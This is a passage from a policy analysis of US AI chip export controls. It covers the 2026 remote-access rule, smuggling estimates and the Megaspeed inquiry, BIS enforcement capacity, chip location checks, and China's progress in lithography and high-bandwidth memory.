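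### Promoting American AI exports

In July 2025, the administration also set up the American AI Exports Program by executive order. The accompanying AI Action Plan, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, promises America's "full AI technology stack", from hardware to applications, to countries that join its "AI alliance". Groups of companies had until 30 June 2026 to propose packages, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A chosen package may get diplomatic support, priority in licensing review and a referral to the Export-Import Bank, which helps finance American exports.

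Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS had planned to ration chips and reward better security with access, whereas the new programme starts from the aim of selling more. Security and higher sales can be compatible, because a package run by an American company may be easier to monitor than loose chips sold through a distributor, but licensing priority does not itself make a data centre secure.

### Compared with civil nuclear cooperation agreements

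The Diffusion Rule and the Gulf deals resemble American civil nuclear cooperation, in which the United States also offers technology to countries that accept its conditions. The closest match was the rule's offer to double a country's cap in exchange for government assurances. In nuclear trade, the partner government makes its commitments in a 123 agreement, and American companies then apply for licences under it. A 123 agreement with Saudi Arabia is now before Congress.

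The conditions on nuclear exports have a firmer legal basis than those in the AI Diffusion Rule. In 1978 Congress wrote nine of them into the Atomic Energy Act, including safeguards on what the United States supplies, an American veto over its reprocessing or transfer to others, and a right to demand its return if a non-weapon state tests a nuclear device. Congress has set no such list for chips, and BIS wrote the rule's tiers, caps and security standards itself under its broad authority in the Export Control Reform Act.

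Congress also has a larger role in nuclear agreements than in chip controls. A 123 agreement that meets all nine conditions, like the Saudi one, takes effect after a 90-day review unless Congress blocks it. If the president exempts a partner from a condition, both houses must vote to approve the agreement. India's agreement needed such a vote in 2008 because of its unsafeguarded plants. The Diffusion Rule took effect on the day BIS announced it. Congress could have cancelled the rule under the Congressional Review Act but did not have to approve it. The Gulf chip deals did not go through a 90-day review either.

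In practice, the difference is smaller when the president wants an agreement that meets the conditions, because Congress can then stop it only with enough votes to override a veto, as with a chip rule. The nuclear law matters more when a president wants to give a partner easier terms than it allows.

One administration can still delay another's nuclear policy. President Bush withdrew an agreement with Russia from Congress in 2008 after Russia's war in Georgia, and President Obama resubmitted it in 2010. An administration can also refuse exports under an existing agreement, as the first Trump administration did in 2018 when it tightened nuclear licensing for China. But an administration can't remove the Act's conditions alone, and partners usually remain bound by safeguards on what they have received even after an agreement ends.

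The Diffusion Rule's offers had no such protection. A middle-tier government that began strengthening its own export controls in January 2025, hoping to double its cap, would have lost that reward within four months. Other governments may be slower to change their laws the next time a U.S. administration offers such a bargain.

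## Smuggling, rented computing power and the November 2026 rule

BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, so until November 2026 most buyers in Malaysia or Thailand could import Nvidia's best chips without a licence. Smugglers ship some of these chips on to China, which breaks American law. Chinese companies also rent chips that stay abroad and use them over a network, which was generally lawful until 19 November 2026. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

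### How many restricted chips reached China

Analysts have to infer the number of smuggled AI chips from indirect evidence. In June 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an estimate by Grunewald and Tim Fist that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide partly because they relied largely on press reports about particular deals and sellers. Sellers may exaggerate what they can supply, and nobody knows how many deals reporters missed.

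Customs records offer a partial check, because two countries should record roughly the same trade between them. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. This gap would appear if smugglers hid the servers from Malaysian customs but declared them on arrival. They would have little reason to hide them in China, where restricted Nvidia chips are bought and sold like other goods, according to GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025). At about $300,000 per eight-chip server, the $3.2 billion gap would pay for about 85,000 chips.

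The largest estimate comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 4 December 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. The estimate is based partly on private supply-chain data, which shows more chips leaving factories than the firm can find in data centres outside China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts the figure into as many as 1.5 million chips, or one kilowatt each, which is about what a newer Nvidia chip draws by itself. With the rest of the server and the cooling, an H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts and a B200 about 2, so if the 1.5 gigawatts is the total power of the data centres, the number of chips is between 750,000 and one million.

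Nanos and colleagues also use public trade data. The value of servers that China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan records exporting to China. Much of this gap arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was shipped, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. The customs category also includes ordinary servers. But servers on the Malaysian and Indonesian routes averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, a price that only AI servers reach, and the average jumped in 2026. The analysts conclude that at least $11 billion worth of servers moved along these routes in 2026. At $400,000 a server and eight chips per server, that would be about 220,000 chips.

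The analysts call these public figures "infallible", which is too strong. A high price suggests that a server contains AI chips, but it doesn't show whether the seller had a licence, and some of China's recorded imports may be licensed H200s. The total could also be too low, because it leaves out chips re-exported from the United States, which they believe are the largest source.

| Estimate | Period | Main evidence | Result |
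| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 2024 | Press reports of deals and sellers | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips; median 140,000 |
| Juniewicz | 2024–2025 | Chinese and Malaysian customs records | Over $3 billion through Malaysia alone |
| Nanos and colleagues | 2026 | Prices and volumes in trade data | At least $11 billion |
| Nanos and colleagues | Total up to late 2026 | Private supply-chain data | Over 1.5 gigawatts |

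These estimates cover different years and routes, so they don't contradict one another. The first three suggest that several hundred thousand chips have been smuggled since the start of 2024. The 1.5-gigawatt figure may be right, but outsiders can't check it. Even the lower number is far more than the roughly 40,000 chips that Grunewald estimates have reached mainland China legally under the H200 licences.

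### Guilty pleas and accusations

Prosecutors have proved only a small part of this trade. The Texas company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s that they had exported or tried to export. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases in which smugglers used shell companies and false paperwork to move hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips.

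The larger cases are still accusations. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. A Bangkok firm linked to the case reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers. Grunewald points out that running them would take more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. That makes it doubtful that the servers stayed in Thailand, though it doesn't show who moved them or what the co-founder knew. In Singapore, the head of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation.

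In most of these cases, a little-known company ordered far more chips than its business seemed to need, and suppliers filled the order. A supplier could notice such an order without special technology.

### The Megaspeed inquiry

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025.

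The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), the department asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. BIS agents and local police carried out a check in Singapore in June, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

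Late in 2025, Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips, but could not find the other 50,000. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it has not published a count. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. The missing 50,000 are a reason for suspicion, but they are hard to interpret without the results of the later visits.

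House Democrats have asked the Commerce Department whether Nvidia contacted the investigators examining Megaspeed and whether anyone halted the inquiry. Bloomberg had reported that Nvidia's top lawyer contacted them to ask about it. The Justice Department's public statement did not accuse Nvidia or any Commerce official of wrongdoing.

### Why renting was lawful

American export rules cover goods, software and technology that move to another country or another user. A customer who rents a chip in Malaysia sends it data and gets results back, but never receives the chip. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power this way was not subject to its rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). That position made sense when export controls on computers mostly concerned who could take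 them apart or carry them off, but it became harder to defend once the United States was trying to deny China the computing power itself.

Since October 2023, a data-centre owner with a Chinese parent company has needed a licence for the chips wherever it was located, so a Chinese company could rent from an independent foreign firm but could not freely set up its own data centre abroad. The dispute about Megaspeed was therefore mainly about who owned it. Megaspeed reportedly borrowed money from Alibaba, using its Malaysian business as security. When *New York Times* reporters visited its Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and were told that most of the directors were in China. BIS also warned in May 2025 that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that a data centre would train AI models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons programmes.

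In the new rule, BIS also makes claims about the legal status of earlier rentals, which Morrison Foerster calls significant but contestable. If BIS tries to punish a company for renting chips before November, the company can cite the agency's own advice.

### What the November rule requires

Under the first part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies that are headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS reviews these applications case by case. In American export law, a seller "knows" something if it is aware that it is highly probable, so failing to ask does not exempt the seller from the rule.

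TPP is the BIS measure of chip speed, and an H100 has 15,824:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

A data centre using B200s, which have about 36,000 TPP each, would reach the limit at 333 chips. The limit applies to all of a site's Chinese customers combined, and to the combined total of linked data centres, meaning sites that share work and data as a single system. An operator that rents 400 H100s to Chinese customers at each of two linked sites has a total of about 12,700,000 TPP and needs a licence, although neither site would need one alone.

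This limit would stop a Chinese company from renting enough chips at one site to train the largest models. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold that the Diffusion Rule used for model weights. The company could still train smaller models. DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million H800 GPU-hours. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, so 758 of them could do that work in about five months.

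The rule also applies when an operator changes its customers after the chips arrive. A data centre that bought chips for European clients needs a licence if it later rents more than the limit to a Chinese company, even if someone else imported the chips. Recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social-media users see, are exempt if the operator meets reporting and checking requirements. To use that exemption honestly, an operator has to know what its customers are running.

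Operators that already rented more computing power than the limit to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or stop. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The threat is to future supplies, probably because an existing customer's continued use of installed chips involves no new export.

The second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are. BIS chose these countries because it considers the risk of diversion there too high. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent don't need this licence if the seller reports the shipments, but they still need a licence to serve Chinese customers above the limit.

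| Planned use of new chips | Licence under the November rule |
| --- | --- |
| Malaysian-owned data centre in Malaysia, no Chinese customers | Yes, because of the destination |
| American-owned data centre in Malaysia, no Chinese customers | No, but the seller must report the shipment |
| American-owned data centre in Malaysia, 1,000 H100s rented to a Chinese company | Yes, because of the customer |
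| French-owned data centre in France, 500 H100s rented to a Chinese company | No |
| The same French data centre, 1,000 H100s rented to a Chinese company | Yes, because of the customer |

The rule leaves at least one large gap. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company can lawfully build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. Chips sold and used inside the United States are not exported, so an export rule doesn't easily cover them. On 12 November, a group of senators asked the Commerce Department to deal with the American subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let BIS control remote use without tying each restriction to a shipment.

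### Objections and first effects

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the rule, may not have wanted it. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted in TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that Commerce had resisted to the end. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly accused Commerce of blocking action for months. If the bureau was pushed into the rule, it may be slow to enforce it, especially since it has a lot of discretion over licences.

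China called the rule "economic coercion". Companies had no chance to comment before it took effect. Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that this procedure is often reserved for emergencies. Companies can now comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the limit and the treatment of linked sites to be main subjects. The five countries also have reason to object. A Malaysian company with no Chinese customers must now get American permission for chips that a nearby American rival can import freely.

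President Trump added to the uncertainty on 20 November, when he told reporters that the United States was not allowing data centres to go into other countries, "because China will take all of them". The rule does allow them, and he said he had not yet briefed his officials.

According to press reports collected by Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Super Micro told customers there that they could not ship existing orders. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had put loans for related projects on hold. All this happened within about two weeks, before BIS could have decided many applications. It shows how much suppliers fear losing access to American technology, but some of the lost business was probably legitimate.

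Governments also risk penalties under the rule. If a country tolerates evasion, Washington may restrict its exports to the United States or require licences for more of its chip imports.

### What BIS can check

BIS has roughly 500 to 600 employees and must police every dual-use good the United States exports. Congress gave it $191 million for the 2025 fiscal year and about $235 million for 2026. Megaspeed's reported purchases cost about twenty times the 2026 amount.

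BIS depends mainly on about a dozen export control officers for checks abroad. When CNAS published its estimate in 2025, one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. In an end-use check, an official visits a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are there and being used properly. BIS made about 1,500 of these checks worldwide in 2023, few of them for AI chips. By comparison, IAEA inspectors make about 3,000 inspections and other verification visits a year for nuclear material alone.

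Under the November rule, BIS must now process applications from five more countries and find out whether data centres on every continent are serving Chinese customers, who may rent through a subsidiary or a reseller. The data centres' operators will do most of the checking and must investigate who owns their customers. They know more than BIS about who uses their machines, but they lose revenue when they turn a customer away.

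*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that the chip controls assume officials can verify how a buyer uses the chips after the sale and detect diversion through other countries, but the controls themselves give officials no way to do either. The paper says regulators could already use cloud providers' billing records as a check, since providers record who used which chips and for how long. Identity checks on customers would take a little more work. Coordination is the hard part, because a customer refused by one provider can split its business among several others.

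### Location checks built into chips

Some members of Congress want advanced chips to include a way of verifying their location. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to add one within 180 days of the law's passage. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved or tampered with.

Asher Brass and Onni Aarne described a way to check a chip's location in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). A trusted server sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip in 5 milliseconds can be at most 500 kilometres away. The nearest part of China is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a round trip would take about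 20 milliseconds, so a chip that answers a Singapore server within 5 milliseconds is not in China.

The owner can make a chip look further away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look closer. This is useful because a smuggler wants a chip in China to look as if it were still in Singapore. The method is less precise where internet connections are slow or where the approved site is close to the Chinese border, but it only has to show that the chip is still in the right region, not which building it is in.

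Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that uses these delays to estimate a chip's location. It is uncertain whether the software would work against an owner determined to defeat it. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could leave a cheap device with the key in Singapore and ship the chip to China. An owner could also disconnect the chip, and BIS would know only that it had stopped responding. Because a broken chip would also stop responding, someone would still have to visit to find out what had happened.

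Under the realistic standard Ansari proposes, tampering with such hardware should leave evidence, as it does with an IAEA seal, even if nobody can make tampering impossible. Location checks are much easier to build than meters that record how much computation a chip performs. Ansari cites estimates that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to get into enough chips.

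In August 2025, Nvidia objected strongly to mandatory controls inside its products, arguing that remote "kill switches" and hidden access would give hackers a way in and damage trust in American technology. That is a good argument against letting Washington disable chips remotely, but a location check doesn't require that power. The commercial objection is more convincing, because a legal requirement to report locations would strengthen the case China's internet regulator can make for buying Chinese chips. GamersNexus reports that the regulator had already demanded answers about possible American backdoors in Nvidia products.

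A location check also does nothing about renting, since a rented chip is where its owner said it would be. But it would be a cheap way to narrow the search for smuggled chips, because BIS could send its few officers to the data centres whose chips had stopped responding to the check.

### Compared with nuclear safeguards

Chips are far easier to count than plutonium because each one has a serial number and is either in its server or not. Measurement error at a large reprocessing plant can hide the loss of enough plutonium for several bombs.

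Inspectors can therefore detect missing chips by checking a small random sample. Suppose 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips really were missing. An inspector who chose ten serial numbers at random and asked to see those chips would have about a 99 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1 percent of a large stock were gone, 300 random checks would reveal a loss 95 percent of the time. Chip inspectors could also tolerate small losses, because a hundred stolen H100s would not give a country a new military capability, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium might.

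Yet the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium in Japan would probably attract attention sooner than the loss of several thousand chips in Malaysia. Japan must declare its plutonium to the IAEA, whose inspectors have a right to check it. No government has to declare its AI chips to anyone outside the country, and no international inspector can ask to see them. BIS could visit Megaspeed in Singapore because the local authorities cooperated. Nvidia supplied the count of Megaspeed's chips, which it had sold and had an interest in finding.

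The lack of an inspectorate is the more important of the two differences. Inspectors had measured Iran's enriched uranium precisely, but they lost track of it once Iran stopped letting them in. When inspectors do have access, they can often make up for poor measurement with cameras and seals, as they do at reprocessing plants.

Violations of the chip controls are easier to punish than nuclear violations. A single veto can block the UN Security Council's response to a nuclear violation, while the United States can prosecute chip smugglers and cut off a company's supplies by itself. Suppliers' quick reaction to the November rule suggests the threat is credible. But severe penalties deter few people if officials seldom find violations, and officials have mostly left detection to journalists, analysts and Nvidia.

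Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, describe an international system that might include a registry of chip factories, advanced chips and large data centres, with inspectors to oversee production. Their system has a more ambitious purpose, to verify rules about how countries develop AI, and would require special hardware. A registry and random visits alone would need only serial numbers and the consent of the countries that host the data centres. China would not have to admit inspectors, because they could find that chips were missing from Malaysia or Thailand without following the chips into China.

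Chip inspectors, unlike nuclear inspectors, would also need to see customer records. Counting every chip in a data centre would confirm that none had been smuggled, but a Chinese company could still be renting all of them.

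## How long China will depend on foreign chips and tools

China relies on smuggled and rented chips largely because its own factories can't yet make enough good ones. How long that lasts depends on whether China can make good AI chips, whether it can make enough of them, and whether better algorithms let its developers manage with fewer. According to the research group Epoch AI, Huawei's best chip in 2026 is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei also can't make many of them, mainly because it lacks high-bandwidth memory. Yet the best Chinese AI models are only months behind the best American ones.

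### Printing fine circuits with older machines

SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints its most advanced chips with ASML's immersion DUV machines. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7 nm chips to machines the country stockpiled before the export restrictions, rather than to Chinese-made ones.

An immersion machine can print parallel lines about 80 nm apart in one exposure. To print lines 40 nm apart, the factory splits the pattern between two masks, the plates that carry the circuit design. It prints every second line with the first mask, then the lines in between with the second. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* compares this to overlaying several simple stencils to make one detailed picture.

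Each extra pass needs its own mask, a fresh light-sensitive coating and usually another round of etching. It must line up with the previous pass to within a few nanometres, and it adds another risk of damaging the chip. Suppose each pass leaves 99.5 percent of chips undamaged and a chip has 20 finely patterned layers. About 90 percent of chips would survive one pass per layer, but only 67 percent would survive four. Four passes would also take about four times as much machine time for those layers.

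Defects reduce the yield of large chips most, because a single defect can ruin a whole die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuit. Epoch AI calculates that if 70 percent of SMIC's phone processors work, at 137 square millimetres each, the same density of defects would leave only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies working. The 70 percent is an assumption, but larger dies have lower yields whatever the true figure is. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025 had two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. By the same formula, the smaller dies raise the yield from about 18 to 35 percent.

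TechInsights took apart a Huawei phone and found a processor that SMIC had made with DUV lithography on its newest process, N+3 (*Can China even build data center AI chips?*, 2026). TechInsights expects low yields when SMIC uses N+3 for AI chips, which are much larger.

SMIC's N+3 process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to be only 20 percent denser by 2028, by which time TSMC should have advanced too. SMIC also takes about eight months to get from starting a wafer to finishing an Ascend chip, compared with three at TSMC for similar processes, according to JP Morgan estimates cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

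### Chinese lithography machines

SMIC could make chips this way for many years, but it would still depend on ASML for machines and maintenance. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (July 2026) identified a little-known state company, Shanghai Aishengna, as the maker of China's first mass-produced immersion DUV machines. The company reportedly planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML makes about 130 a year, according to James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026).

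These production figures come from unnamed sources, and the machines must also run reliably once built. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant quoted in *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026), stressed how hard it is to keep such a machine running day and night for a year. A source told The Straits Times that Aishengna's machine needs more testing and is far from matching ASML's.

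China is further behind in EUV. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen by early 2025. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The team used parts from old ASML machines and export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon, and struggled to find a substitute for the precision mirrors that Zeiss makes for ASML. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

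In October 2026, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a separate 15-watt EUV light source. Li (2026) reports in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that the company claims 90 percent of the parts are Chinese, and that mass production is three to five years away. ASML's production machines use 250 watts or more. A 15-watt source would take about 17 times as long as a 250-watt source to give a wafer the same dose of light.

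Chinese companies and their backers have reasons to exaggerate this progress. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), two South Korean professors said such announcements can attract funding and put pressure on Washington to relax its controls. One of them said China announced an earlier kind of DUV machine a few years ago, and he had still not heard of anyone using it in mass production. An undated CSIS paper repeated reports that Huawei aimed to make 5 nm chips with EUV by 2026, which has not happened. Still, Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed in October that Chinese EUV lithography is being developed, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

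AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* draws on ASML's history to suggest that China will make immersion DUV machines on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s and EUV machines in the late 2030s. ASML took 18 years to go from its first EUV prototype in 2001 to the first commercial chips in 2019. At that pace, China would reach the same stage in 2043, so the forecast already assumes that China moves faster than ASML did.

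That is reasonable, since China knows that EUV works and has hired people who built it. But ASML could buy parts from about 5,100 suppliers, and China has to replace many of them. It seems plausible that China will make a few working chips by about 2030, but it would be surprising if it had enough machines to supply a large chip industry before the mid-2030s.

### Huawei's output and the memory shortage

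Fabrication is not the main limit on how many AI chips Huawei can make today. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, from September 2025, estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. Each wafer fits about 140 dies of the size used in the Ascend 950. Even if only 35 percent of the dies worked, 20,000 of those wafers a month would be enough for about 6 million Ascends a year.

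Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million in 2026, because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory. To reach that number, it added up how many chips each source of memory could support:

| Memory | Huawei AI chips in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Slower, ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign stockpile, and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
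| High-bandwidth memory smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The smuggling figures are speculative, because Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors. The 240,000 figure may also be too high. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making high-bandwidth memory in volume. Huawei was shipping its own brand of this memory without saying who made it.

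Huawei's stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory should run out this year. Huawei built it up before the United States restricted sales of this memory in December 2024, so the control is only now having its full effect. Some of Huawei's processors also came from abroad. McGuire says in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, which makes Huawei's past output a poor guide to what China can produce alone.

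Huawei's 1.5 million chips have about the computing power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output this year equals about 23 million H100s, so Huawei produces less than 4 percent as much computing power. McGuire, who supports the controls, also estimated about 4 percent for 2026, using deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's production. Both estimates rely on the companies' published specifications, which probably overstate Huawei's relative performance because its software is less mature than Nvidia's.

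The memory shortage should ease. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is expected to increase the number of wafers it uses for high-bandwidth memory from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later. In Epoch AI's model, which counts only Chinese-made memory for Huawei, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory in 2026 and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte:

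73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

By 2028, Nvidia has only 11 times as much memory, but its chips have improved so much that it gets 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte:

11 × 9 ≈ 100

Huawei would therefore still make only about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028. Even if Chinese memory production grew 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

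Huawei may do somewhat better than this. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that the company has brought forward the training version of its next chip by three quarters, though it admits it can't meet demand. Huawei also links thousands of chips into one system, which partly makes up for each chip's weakness. But a faster design doesn't produce more memory, and a larger system uses more chips.

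| Part of the chain | China in 2026 | Foreign leader | When China might do without foreign supply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immersion DUV | About 5 machines planned | ASML: about 130 a year | Mid-2030s (AI Futures Project) |
| EUV | A prototype that has made no chips | ASML: in commercial use since 2019 | Late 2030s (AI Futures Project) |
| Fabrication | SMIC: 113 million transistors per mm² | TSMC: 224 million | Not before Chinese lithography machines are ready |
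| High-bandwidth memory | Little or no volume production | Two South Korean firms and one American | Some supply by 2028, but still short in 2030 (Epoch AI) |
| AI chips | Huawei: equal to 880,000 H100s | Nvidia: equal to 23 million | Unlikely to catch up by 2030 (Epoch AI) |

### Whether fewer chips are enough

Better algorithms could make the chip shortage matter less. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, is the usual example. Its final training run cost about $5.6 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. That figure excludes earlier experiments, but it is still very low for such a strong model. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) credits DeepSeek's success to better memory management and synthetic (computer-generated) training data, and argues that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint.

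*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) makes a similar argument about Hunyuan-Large, which Tencent trained on Nvidia's H20 chips. Tencent divided the model into many "experts" and used only some of them for each word, which reduced the computation needed. It also did much of the arithmetic with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, which is faster and takes less memory.

These savings are real, but both companies used Nvidia chips that American rules had allowed into China. Their success suggests that the early limits were too loose at least as much as that hardware doesn't matter. When DeepSeek tried to train a later model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help. Epoch AI reports that the two companies could not complete a training run and that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. McGuire notes that DeepSeek still named computing power as its biggest constraint in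 December 2025.

American companies can use better algorithms too, especially when Chinese developers publish theirs. If a new method halves the computing power needed to build a model, a company with 25 times its rival's computing power keeps that advantage, but the rival can now build a model that it previously lacked the computing power to build. Algorithmic progress therefore weakens controls meant to deny China a particular ability more than those meant to keep China behind.

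Today's Chinese models are a better test of the controls than DeepSeek's V3, because the controls have now been in place for four years. These models are some months behind American ones, a much smaller gap than China's own chip production would suggest. But Chinese developers also use stockpiled, licensed, smuggled and rented Nvidia chips, and they can learn from published American research and train their models on American models' answers. The small gap is good evidence that the controls have not kept Chinese developers far behind, but not that they could manage with Chinese chips alone.

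A model trained entirely on Chinese-made chips would come closer to showing that. The CSIS paper argues that China needs only enough computing power in one place for one leading developer, and doesn't have to match the United States. At 40 percent of peak speed, the equivalent of 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the Diffusion Rule, in about a month. Huawei's total output for 2026 is equivalent to almost nine times that many H100s. But its 240,000 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory equal only about 120,000 H100s, so one such cluster would use most of a year's supply of those chips, leaving little for other developers or for running the finished model for customers.

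### Whether the controls speed up substitution

ASML's finance chief, among others, argues that restrictions lead China to build its own tools sooner. The timing gives this some support. The United States began pressing the Dutch over EUV in 2018 and restricted sales to Huawei in 2019. Reuters reports that China's drive to recruit foreign-trained chip experts began in 2019, with signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan. Huawei, which used to rely on foreign suppliers, now coordinates much of the work on replacing them. The controls also push Chinese AI developers towards Huawei's Ascend chips, and Epoch AI expects the developers' complaints and corrections to help Huawei improve its software.

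Huawei's growing market share is weaker evidence. Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that the two firms were set to dominate the country's AI server market as Nvidia retreated. But Beijing has also held back purchases of Nvidia's chips, and a company can lead a market while most of the demand goes unmet.

China's 2014 plan would have brought subsidies for chipmakers and toolmakers even if the United States had never imposed controls. The controls changed what Chinese companies could buy. SMIC had ordered an EUV machine from ASML in 2018, and TSMC made Huawei's most advanced chips until 2020. Without the controls, SMIC would probably have had several years' experience with EUV by now, and Huawei could have used the same TSMC processes as Nvidia. China would have much better AI chips, but its toolmakers would have fewer customers willing to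 try an unproven machine.

Three people involved in the Chinese effort told Reuters that the restrictions had for years slowed progress towards self-sufficiency and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. In February 2026, according to TrendForce, Chinese chip executives wrote that the United States had tried to contain China in design software, silicon wafers and chipmaking tools. Executives who want state support have a reason to stress such problems, but the people who spoke to Reuters had no obvious reason to exaggerate the success of American policy.

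Comparing controlled tools with similar uncontrolled ones could help separate the effect of the controls from that of Chinese policy. China can subsidize its own versions of both, so if the controls are causing chipmakers to switch to Chinese tools, Chinese toolmakers should gain market share faster where foreign tools are restricted.

Hybrid bonding machines, which join stacked chips through tiny copper pads, are a useful case because export controls largely don't cover them. Epoch AI reports that China's share of sales at Besi, a leading Dutch maker, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Even so, the Chinese toolmaker Naura introduced its own hybrid bonder in March 2026. Chinese companies evidently buy foreign machines when they can, and Chinese toolmakers develop substitutes anyway.

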